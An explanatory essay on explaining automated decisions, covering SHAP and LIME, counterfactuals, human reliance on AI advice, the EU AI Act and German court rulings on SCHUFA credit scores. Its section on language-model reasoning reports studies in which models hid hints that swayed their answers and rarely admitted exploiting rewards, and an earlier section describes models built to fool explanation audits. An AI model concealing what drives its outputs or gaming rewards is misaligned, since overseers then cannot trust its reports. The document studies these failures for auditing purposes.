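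They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, because the nearest one may involve a correct fact that the person can't change. That doesn't help J much, since the only other counterfactual removes both entries. Unless changing some other input would change the decision, J has to contest the access entry, and an honest explanation would make that clear before J spent money on the debt.

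Counterfactuals can be evidence that a model discriminates, but not that it doesn't. Wachter and colleagues built a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades. Some of its counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which showed that race affected those predictions. But race may still have affected a prediction even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual changes only some of the inputs that the prediction depends on.

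### Three tests

The agency can test fidelity by using the explanation to predict what the model will do. J's LIME stand-in predicts badly for the debt-only file, giving it 0.08, just enough for a flag, when the model gives it 0.05 and no flag. Checking that SHAP's shares add up to the output does not test fidelity, because the method guarantees that they will. Shares of 0.01 and 0.22 would also add up to J's 0.23. A counterfactual is easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can run the altered file.

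Another useful test is to run the method on a model whose workings are known. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with unrelated inputs, an input's share is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. If 20% of staff have a debt, and debt scores 3 on the old points table, SHAP should give J's debt a share of 3 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.4. Getting 2.4 shows that the software works, but not that the method is reliable on a complicated model.

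To test stability, the agency would make a trivial change to J's file, such as correcting the debt by €50, and compare the explanations. It should first run the method twice on the same file, because LIME and most versions of SHAP use random samples and can give different explanations even when nothing has changed. An unstable explanation may still be accurate. If a €50 correction moves J's risk from 0.25 to 0.06, the explanation should change too, and the agency has found a fault in the model.

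The remaining test is whether different explanation methods agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. 88% said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 84% said they had often found that the methods disagreed.

Krishna and colleagues then proposed six measures of agreement. The most lenient is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. Three stricter versions also require those inputs to have the same rank, the same sign (whether they raise or lower the score), or both. The last two compare how the explanations rank a chosen set of inputs, one by correlation and the other pair by pair.

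The researchers compared six explanation methods on several datasets, including COMPAS data with seven inputs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Agreement looked better on a more lenient measure, the share of inputs that two methods' top-five lists have in common. But any two lists of five from seven inputs share at least three, so the score can't fall below 60%, and lists picked at random would average 71%. The methods disagreed more on credit data with 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, however, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

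In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they dealt with conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two methods can disagree without either having failed. SHAP gives J's debt 0.09 because it averages over two orders, while LIME gives it nearly 0.15 if it is fitted only to cases very close to J's file. Both figures are correct answers to different questions. An agency should therefore decide which question it needs to answer before it sees any results. Otherwise the vendor could run six methods and hand over whichever explanation looked best.

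Agreement can mislead as well, because two methods can share a mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanations disagree when they train a model. That might well produce models that are easier to explain, but an auditor could no longer treat agreement as independent evidence that the explanations are right.

### Models built to deceive

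The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to cheat. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) considered a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will inspect its explanations. They built models that decided about real people purely by race or gender, yet LIME and SHAP could produce harmless-looking explanations for them. Both methods learn about a model from artificial files, which often look different from any real person's, so a model can treat the two differently.

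As with the résumé screeners, counting outcomes would work better than reading explanations, because all of these models' favourable results went to one group. An auditor of J's agency should insist on seeing the model's outputs for real staff, and check that the agency is using the model that was tested.

### Explanations that fit too many models

An explanation can be honest and pass every test, and still tell its reader very little. These two models give J the same risk and the same Shapley values, 0.09 for the debt and 0.14 for the records access:

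| Entries left on J's file | Agency's model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Debt only | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Records access only | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the other model, clearing the debt would lift the flag. J can't tell from the Shapley values which model the agency uses, so J doesn't know whether clearing the debt would work.

Ulrike von Luxburg's research group at the University of Tübingen has given a general version of this argument. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, begin with the set of all the models that the reader thinks the agency might be using. J's score rules out some of them and leaves a smaller set, F_predict. The explanation may rule out more and leave F_explain. They call the explanation informative if

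R(F_explain) < R(F_predict)

where R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the models in a set can fit random labels. If some model in the set can match almost any series of coin tosses, then the reader still knows almost nothing about how the agency's model treats other files.

The proof is easiest to follow for gradient explanations, which show how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. If the model is linear, J's score and those slopes determine the whole model. But if it could be any smooth function, someone could take any model that gives J the right score and adjust it only in a tiny region around J until the slopes matched, without changing its outputs for a given sample of other people. Knowing the slopes therefore wouldn't help predict the model's outputs for those people.

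Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. Counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, but informative if there is a limit on how fast its output can change. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree must be shallow. SHAP also recovers the parts of an additive model exactly, although a reader could look at that model's curves instead. The guarantees are strongest for the models that people least need explained, which is another reason to prefer an interpretable model when one performs well enough.

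They conclude that local explanations provide no tangible information about complex models. That is fair for questions about how the model treats other people, or how it would treat J after several changes, but too strong for narrower questions. If the agency truthfully tells J that the same file without the access entry would score 0.05, J has learned something useful, however complicated the model is. But that score may no longer be right if J's file changes in some other way before the agency scores it again. The proofs also cover every model in a very large set, and the one the agency bought may behave much more predictably than most of them. An explanation alone can't show that, so the agency would have to provide separate evidence.

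### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), by the same research group, proposes printing such evidence on a card next to the explanation. The provider would use the card to state how far the explanation holds and what the reader may conclude from it.

They imagine a bank that refuses a 32-year-old a loan and advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she reaches that balance. She is assuming that the advice will still hold when she is older, and that saving more than $14,000 wouldn't count against her. She may also assume that the bank gives similar applicants the same advice. A complicated model can violate all three assumptions, and she can't find that out from the counterfactual.

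One sample card, for a decision tree trained on old German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credit make no difference, but changing jobs or having more or fewer dependants might. Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could undo the benefit of saving, so this warning may be more useful than the advice.

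Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative if it comes with a region around it, or around the original file, in which it remains valid. Their card for SHAP shows a doctor the SHAP values of a patient and the 50 most similar patients, along with the range of changes in the prediction when only one input, such as age, varies. In one example, the SHAP values seemed to rise with age, while the patient's predicted risk fell. If the range on the card is wide, the doctor should not use the SHAP plot to judge what the model would predict at another age.

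A card for J might read:

> Without the records-access entry, your risk would be 0.05 and the system would not flag you. This holds for any debt up to €12,000, but a new security infraction could change it. Clearing the debt alone would not remove the flag.

This would fix the misunderstanding that the Shapley values caused, and it makes the agency responsible for stating the limits. But if the slightest alteration changes the model's answer, the agency can only state on the card that the advice covers almost nothing, so J has no usable advice. The card also gives no reason why records access should count against anyone, and it stops being true when the agency changes the model.

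The card's reliability also depends on the provider's calculations. A program can work out the exact region for a decision tree, but for a large neural network the agency might have to test a sample of files and could miss exceptions. A dishonest vendor could invent the region, so an auditor would have to recompute some of the cards. There is also no evidence yet that people understand the cards, because Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. An agency could run a small study by asking staff, with and without the card, which of several changes would remove a flag.

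### Reasons written by a language model

Suppose the agency gives J's file to a large language model, which recommends a review, with the explanation that J's records access suggests deliberate collection of secrets. This explanation is more text generated by the same system that wrote the recommendation. It might describe what influenced the recommendation, but it isn't a record of the computation. LIME and SHAP at least calculate their explanations from how a model behaves on different files.

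Many newer models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is a better candidate for an explanation because the answer comes after the reasoning and can depend on it. Lanham and colleagues tested this dependence by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. They found that how much the answer depends on the reasoning varies from task to task.

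In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether reasoning models disclose what influences their answers. They inserted hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, mentioned the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a thorough-looking explanation is no more trustworthy. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

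Young ran the same kind of test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to a user's opinion (53.9%).

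The higher figures are encouraging, but they depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little. Even at a rate of 89.9%, about one influenced answer in ten would not mention what influenced it.

The answer a user sees may disclose less than the full reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. He suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it, but a keyword count can't show this, since answers are shorter and have less room to mention anything. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, examines this gap more closely. It also cites work on "Reasoning Theater", which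 examined models' internal activity and found that some settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning that doesn't affect it. If J's agency uses such a model, it should at least keep the full reasoning for auditors, but not treat it as the true reason for a recommendation.

Reasoning text can still be a useful warning. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that it can help people monitor a model even when it doesn't faithfully reflect the computation. If a model's reasoning mentions J's nationality as a ground for suspicion, the agency should investigate. The agency learns much less from reasoning that doesn't mention nationality, because these experiments show how often models leave out an influence. The experiments may even understate the problem, since the researchers planted each hint and knew what to look for, whereas nobody knows in advance which detail in a real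 personnel file swayed the model.

The agency can plant details of its own, for example by adding an unsupported remark such as "her supervisor has a bad feeling about her" to each of 200 practice files. If the recommendation changes in 40 files and the written reason mentions the remark in 16 of those, the acknowledgement rate is 40%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. The agency should also rerun the original files, because some recommendations may change by chance. If hardly any do, it has found, without relying on the model's reasons, that such remarks can change the outcome for about one employee in five.

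## What the operator needs in order to accept or override an output

J's reviewer should follow the system's output when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, within the time the agency allows for each file. If the agency has gone back to its points table, the reviewer can see exactly why J scored 7 but still has to work out whether J is a security concern.

Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) attributes over-reliance to automation bias, where people trust a system more than they should, and under-reliance to algorithmic aversion, where its past errors make them trust it too little. It also distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. If J's supervisor had permitted the records access, upholding the flag would be an error of commission. Ignoring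 a worrying report about a colleague because the colleague scored only 4 would be an error of omission.

### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepts. This exaggerates the system's influence, because the operator might have made some of the same mistakes alone. It is better to record a judgment before the operator sees the output and another one afterwards. In this invented trial, a reviewer judges 200 practice files, and the system is right about 150 of them:

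| System's output | Reviewer's first judgment | Files | Right after seeing the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 28 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The reviewer abandoned 12 of 40 correct judgments after seeing a wrong output, so over-reliance was 30%. The reviewer kept 20 of 50 wrong judgments after seeing a correct output, so under-reliance was 40%. The simple measure, the share of wrong outputs the reviewer ended up agreeing with, would put over-reliance at 44% (22 of 50), but it includes 10 cases in which the reviewer was wrong before seeing the output.

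The reviewer's accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, higher than the system's 75%. A reviewer who always knew when to switch would have reached 95%.

When people estimate a number, researchers often use the weight of advice,

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's and u₂ is the person's final one. If the reviewer puts J's risk at 10%, a model says 30% and the reviewer moves to 25%, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A high weight is good only if the advice is good.

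An agency has to measure both kinds of error, because a reviewer who dismissed all of the table's flags without reading them would be right 91% of the time.

### Visible models and persuasive explanations

One reason to prefer a readable table is the hope that reviewers will notice its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight inputs, and only some participants saw its weights as well as its predictions.

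People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs, even though copying the model would, on average, have given them better results on typical apartments.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. This happened in both experiments, the first with 1,250 people and the second with 750 people and lower apartment prices.

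The disadvantage of seeing the model's weights disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people estimated every apartment price before they saw the model. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but the difference was no longer significant among those who received it.

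Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues suspect that people overlooked the odd apartment because the weights gave them too much to look at. The last experiment fits that explanation, but it gives stronger evidence that a specific warning works than of why it works. This doesn't mean the agency should hide its table. The researchers were able to design the three-bathroom test because they had read the weights and knew where the model would fail. J's agency could study its table the same way and write warnings for its reviewers.

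Many studies have found that explanations of single outputs improved people's decisions, but usually with models that were much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model alone 87%, and people working with the model 75%. Anything that made people agree with that model more often would have made them more accurate.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*) chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews or book reviews, or to answer law school admission questions, and ended up with about 100 in each condition. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the words behind the recommendation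 highlighted were right 88% of the time.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead helped people when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes there were easy to spot, so participants learned to be careful.

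They also tried showing the case for the other answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In a 2026 experiment by Palod and colleagues, a language model's arguments made people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones, which suggests that the problem persists with newer systems.

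### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, a better explanation may not help much. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) instead tried to change how people used an AI's advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but in a quarter of the pictures it missed the main source of carbohydrates.

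On pictures for which the suggested ingredient was wrong, people working alone picked the right one 49% of the time. People who saw the wrong suggestion with an explanation did so only 8% of the time.

Three other designs made participants click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. Taken together, these designs raised correct answers on the same pictures to 27% and reduced acceptance of the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. On the full task, which included the substitute, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance.

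The three designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Across all the pictures, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with these designs and 56% without them. Since they did much better when the advice was wrong, they probably also rejected some good advice. An agency that worries more about innocent employees than about missed cases might accept that tradeoff.

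People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more, so J's chances could depend on who reviews the file.

### When a person and a model do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). For decisions between fixed options, such as opening or closing J's case, this shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27). Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

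Who was better alone mattered much more. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). When the person was better, the pair usually beat both (g = 0.46). One team of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

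Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. J's reviewer can ask a supervisor about permission, which isn't possible with the table alone, so the agency's case may be closer to the bird example than to the hotel-review example. But the agency should measure whether it is, because a more accurate model is worth having only if the reviewers' final decisions improve, as the break-even calculation showed.

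The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The pattern was similar. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second estimate is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

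In the new analysis, explanations did go with larger gains over people working alone. Language models' explanations might be more useful. It could also be the effect Bansal found, since an explanation that makes people accept more of the AI's outputs, right or wrong, will raise their accuracy whenever the AI is mostly right. The comparison is exploratory and can't separate the two. The analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits having the table add up the entries and the reviewer check whether they are true.

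### Operators at work

Most of these participants were online workers with no professional knowledge of the task and no file to consult. Professionals may do better if they can check the facts. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied staff who screen reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using a risk score. The software had miscalculated some of the inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services. The screeners could see the correct records in the county's data systems and resisted the faulty scores.

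This is encouraging because it happened in real work. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since nobody assigned some screeners to see the records and others not to. But the records are a likely reason, because a screener who saw only the score would have had no way to know it was wrong.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, tested explanations both in an experiment and with a working security team. *SAGE Intrusion Detection System* (Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment, in which 200 lay people decided whether emails were spam with help from a model that was right 88% of the time. Participants scored 73% without explanations and 72% to 74% with SHAP values in various formats, so they would have done better by accepting every verdict from the model.

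When that model let spam through, three of the four explanation formats made people less likely to catch it than no explanation did. Each person saw only one such email per format, and the researchers had created the errors by reversing the model's correct classifications. Explanations of real errors might be more revealing, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In the live trial, Sandia added explanations to a malware detector. Over 79 days, analysts promoted 17 of 2,834 alerts to full investigations. They opened an explanation in 2 of 9 investigations before the new tool arrived and in 2 of 8 afterwards. These numbers are tiny, but the analysts had reasons to skip the explanations, which sat outside their main dashboard. They could also examine the suspicious file itself, and they had other tools they trusted more. Sandia found that explanations were more useful to the people who maintain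 the models, because their job includes finding wrong predictions and retraining the model.

An operator needs a way to tell which outputs deserve trust. *Application of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning to Operations Research*, a later Sandia review by McKenzie, Abel and colleagues (2025), calls explainable AI essential for trust and accountability. But the analysts in the trial already seemed to trust the detector, and agreed with it in 15 of the 16 investigations where it gave a definite answer.

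### What to give the operator

The agency already requires the source and date of each entry and a note of what the table leaves out. For the records access, the screen should also show the list of duties the agency compared it with, so the reviewer can catch the kind of error that the child-welfare screeners caught. The reviewer is also more likely to ask about permission if the screen gives the supervisor's phone number.

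Warnings about known failures should appear only on the files they concern. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's last experiment, the warning appeared on two of the eight test apartments. If all 300 files carried a notice that "the score may be inaccurate", operators would probably soon stop noticing it.

The reviewer also needs some idea of how uncertain the output is, even though showing confidence levels has had little effect on average. A score of 7 out of 13 looks serious, but telling the reviewer that about 9 in 100 flagged employees turn out to be real cases corrects that impression.

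None of this helps a reviewer who has no time to disagree. In Sandia's spam experiment, people took longer to answer when they rejected the model's output than when they accepted it. Suppose J's reviewer needs 15 minutes to confirm a flag and 45 minutes to dismiss one properly, because a dismissal takes phone calls and a written reason. If nine in ten flags are false, a proper review takes 42 minutes on average. If the agency allows an average of 20 minutes per file, the reviewer has time to dismiss only one flag in six.

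Authority to override matters for the same reason. If a reviewer can confirm a flag alone but needs a manager's signature to dismiss it, the agency has made it easier to accept the output than to override it. The agency could require the same written reasons for either decision, and protect reviewers from blame when they close a case on reasonable grounds that later turn out to be wrong.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

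Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stop it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any case, and the system should help them remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

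High-risk uses include recruitment, promotion and dismissal. These duties will apply to such uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, under the 2026 amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it probably doesn't cover J's agency. An ordinary employer that scores job applicants would have to comply.

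Article 14 requires the right abilities but sets no test of whether people use them well. An employer could provide an override button and a training slide about automation bias, and its recruiters could still accept every score. Counting overrides wouldn't show whether the recruiters were judging the scores well, just as the few substitutions on the Army's list didn't settle that question. To find out, the employer would have to plant known errors and see how many its recruiters catch.

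### Two screens for J's reviewer

A bare screen might show this:

> Employee J. Score: 7 of 13. Threshold: 6. HIGH RISK. Confirm or dismiss?

"High risk" is misleading when most flags are false, and the reviewer has nothing to check. A better screen would have two stages:

| Stage | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Before the score | Debt: €9,400, from the credit register, 3 March. J has not yet had a chance to comment. |
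| | Records access: 14 files, from the access log, 11 and 12 May. The agency compared them with a list of J's duties dated 8 January. |
| | Not recorded: temporary duties or a supervisor's permission. Phone the supervisor before deciding. |
| | Your first judgment, with a reason: open a case, close the file or wait for information. |
| After the first judgment | Debt 3 + records access 4 = 7. The threshold is 6. Without either entry there would be no flag. |
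| | About 9 in 100 flagged employees are real cases. An equally accurate table would not flag J. |
| | Warning: a member of J's team was on sick leave that week. The table often wrongly flags people who cover for colleagues. |
| | You may close this file without a manager's approval. The deadline stops while you wait for an answer. |

The date on the list of duties is the most useful detail, because J's duties may have changed since January. If the supervisor confirms that J was covering for a colleague, the reviewer can remove the 4 points and close the file. If the supervisor knows nothing about it, the reviewer has a better reason to open a case than the score alone.

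If reviewers see only flagged files, hiding the score at first won't make their first judgment independent. The agency would have to mix in some files the table did not flag. If there is time to review 300 files a year, including 50 unflagged ones would leave room for only 250 flagged ones, so the agency might do this for a few months and then check how much the score changes reviewers' minds.

The agency should also compare the two screens on practice files. If reviewers found 72 of 120 innocent explanations with the bare screen and 90 of 120 with the fuller one, the improvement would be 15 percentage points, give or take about 12. The margin would be wider if only a few reviewers judged all the files. The agency should also count how many sound flags each group upheld, because a screen full of reasons for doubt could lead reviewers to dismiss real cases.

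## What the affected person is legally entitled to be told

The fuller screen shows the reviewer that J has not yet had a chance to comment on the debt. J can comment only if someone tells J about the flag, and the law determines whether the agency must. Most of the laws in this section exempt national security work or allow exceptions for it, so J may have fewer rights than almost any other employee.

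K, a hypothetical person, applies for a job at a German logistics company. A model scores every applicant from 0 to 100. Recruiters read the applications that score 60 or more, and the software rejects the rest. K scores 52. In the same month, a phone company checks K's credit score and refuses K a contract.

### Two rights of access

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets K ask either company for a copy of the personal data it holds about K, and ask where the data came from, what they are used for and who has received them. This right applies whether or not a computer decided anything. The company normally has a month to answer, and K can insist that it correct mistakes. The company's answer would often be enough for K to find a false entry, such as a debt K has already paid, but it wouldn't show whether the entry affected the result.

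For that, K needs Article 15(1)(h), which adds "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, along with the decision's significance and expected consequences. A company only has to provide this for decisions covered by Article 22, which are those based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on someone or affect them to a similar degree. Article 22 forbids these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can also ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

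The logistics company's rejection of K seems to fit this description, because no recruiter read the application. If a recruiter had glanced at it and clicked "reject", the company could have argued that a human made the decision.

### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau with data on 68 million people, similarly argued that its scores only helped prepare decisions, which banks and phone companies then made. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. taz's *Urteil des EuGH* reports that the Court was worried about a gap in legal protection. The bank makes the decision but doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and if SCHUFA made no decision, it would owe no explanation either.

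The Court therefore held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract. Mondaq's *Update Data Protection No. 161* describes this test both as giving the score a determining role and as relying on it alone. The Court's wording is closer to the first description, since a bank that also checks an applicant's income may still draw strongly on the score.

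An agency can measure how much a score influences reviewers by hiding the score from them, but K can't run that experiment on a phone company. The ruling therefore left K with a right that would be hard to prove.

It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. If recruiters at the logistics company accepted every score, the same reasoning would seem to apply to them, but the employer could answer K's questions itself, so the gap in protection would be smaller.

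### What the explanation has to contain

The next case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria to refuse a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by giving the customer neither meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor a good enough reason for withholding it. The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

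According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation has to let the person check whether the data were accurate and whether the company processed them lawfully. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. Helbing notes in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a full description of every step isn't enough either.

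Suppose the credit bureau's answer to K is one of these:

| Answer | Probably enough? |
|---|---|
| "We use recognised statistical methods to compare you with similar people." | No. It doesn't say which of K's data the bureau used. |
| Forty pages of formulas | No. K can't use them. |
| "We used your two missed payments in 2024, your four credit card applications this year and the age of your oldest account. The missed payments lowered your score most. Without them you would have been accepted." | Probably, if it is true of the model and the phone company's limit. |

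The word "actually" makes this requirement hard to meet for opaque models. The misleading explanation in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment described a procedure that nobody applied. The Court didn't set a limit for such errors, but an organisation that explains its model using a simpler approximation should expect challenges to the explanation's accuracy.

The Court also ruled in Dun & Bradstreet that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't make a general rule denying access to trade secrets. So the bureau can't refuse K just by calling its weights confidential, but K may have to complain or sue before anyone independent reviews that claim. K also has to argue for disclosure without knowing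 what the information is.

### The German judgments of October 2026

Four people tested these principles in court after asking SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores. Each received a letter listing the data SCHUFA held and the scores it had sent to companies in the past year, with a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults, recent credit activity and length of credit history. They argued that this didn't explain the scores. In 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden largely agreed and ordered SCHUFA to give them more information, including about the weights.

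The letters were frustrating because they did not show how much each factor counted. Suppose K's letter rated both recent credit activity and length of credit history as high risk. K should stop applying for credit cards if credit activity counted ten times as much, but could do little except wait if length of history did.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA's four appeals and set aside everything the Dresden court had decided against the company. The Dresden court had not established that the scores were decisive for any contract, which the fuller right to an explanation requires. SCHUFA said the ruling confirmed its practice on the central points.

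The court's reasons are less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the written judgments that the court rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weights would reveal a protected algorithm. Once a score has proved decisive for a contract, the bureau must disclose the rating it gave to every type of data and the relative weight of those ratings. The court also found that the 2023 letters did not explain the calculation transparently, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026).

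Claimants also now have less to prove against SCHUFA. dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* explains that they need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed around the same time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive. Rijo counts six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

The presumption will sometimes be wrong. SCHUFA has no data on people's incomes, so if a bank checks K's score and then refuses a loan because K earns too little, the timing will still suggest that the score was the reason. SCHUFA can try to rebut the presumption, as *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) points out, but it would probably need the bank to say why it refused. Putting this burden on SCHUFA seems fair, since the bank is its customer and K has no access to the bank's files.

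The Dresden court must now decide whether each score was decisive and, if so, how much SCHUFA must disclose. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf* (2026) adds that the claimants may revise two parts of their requests that the Bundesgerichtshof found too vague. The Bundesgerichtshof also doubted that the right to information covers their "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. This is presumably because no company uses that score to decide anything.

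### A right that begins with a refusal

The German ruling gives K a good chance of an explanation from the credit bureau, but only because the phone company has already turned K down. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year and wants to know what to improve first has no right to one under the GDPR as the court reads it.

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) calls this a serious mistake because it turns people's right to control their data into a way of limiting damage afterwards. She expects insurers, fraud detection services and landlords' screening companies to rely on the same threshold. Martin Baumann of the privacy group noyb similarly warns in the Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa* that the requirement gradually erodes the right of access.

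Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation supports telling people the rules before they apply, because an explanation that arrives after a refusal comes too late to help them plan that application. It can still help with the next one if the rules stay the same.

Hubrig also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the ordinary right to a copy of one's data. In July 2026 journalists reported that SCHUFA kept an archive of millions of old records, which it used to develop its models but did not mention when people asked for their data. Until then, people had no way to tell that their copies were incomplete. SCHUFA defended the archive as necessary for scientific work on its scores, and in October it announced that it would include the archive in its answers.

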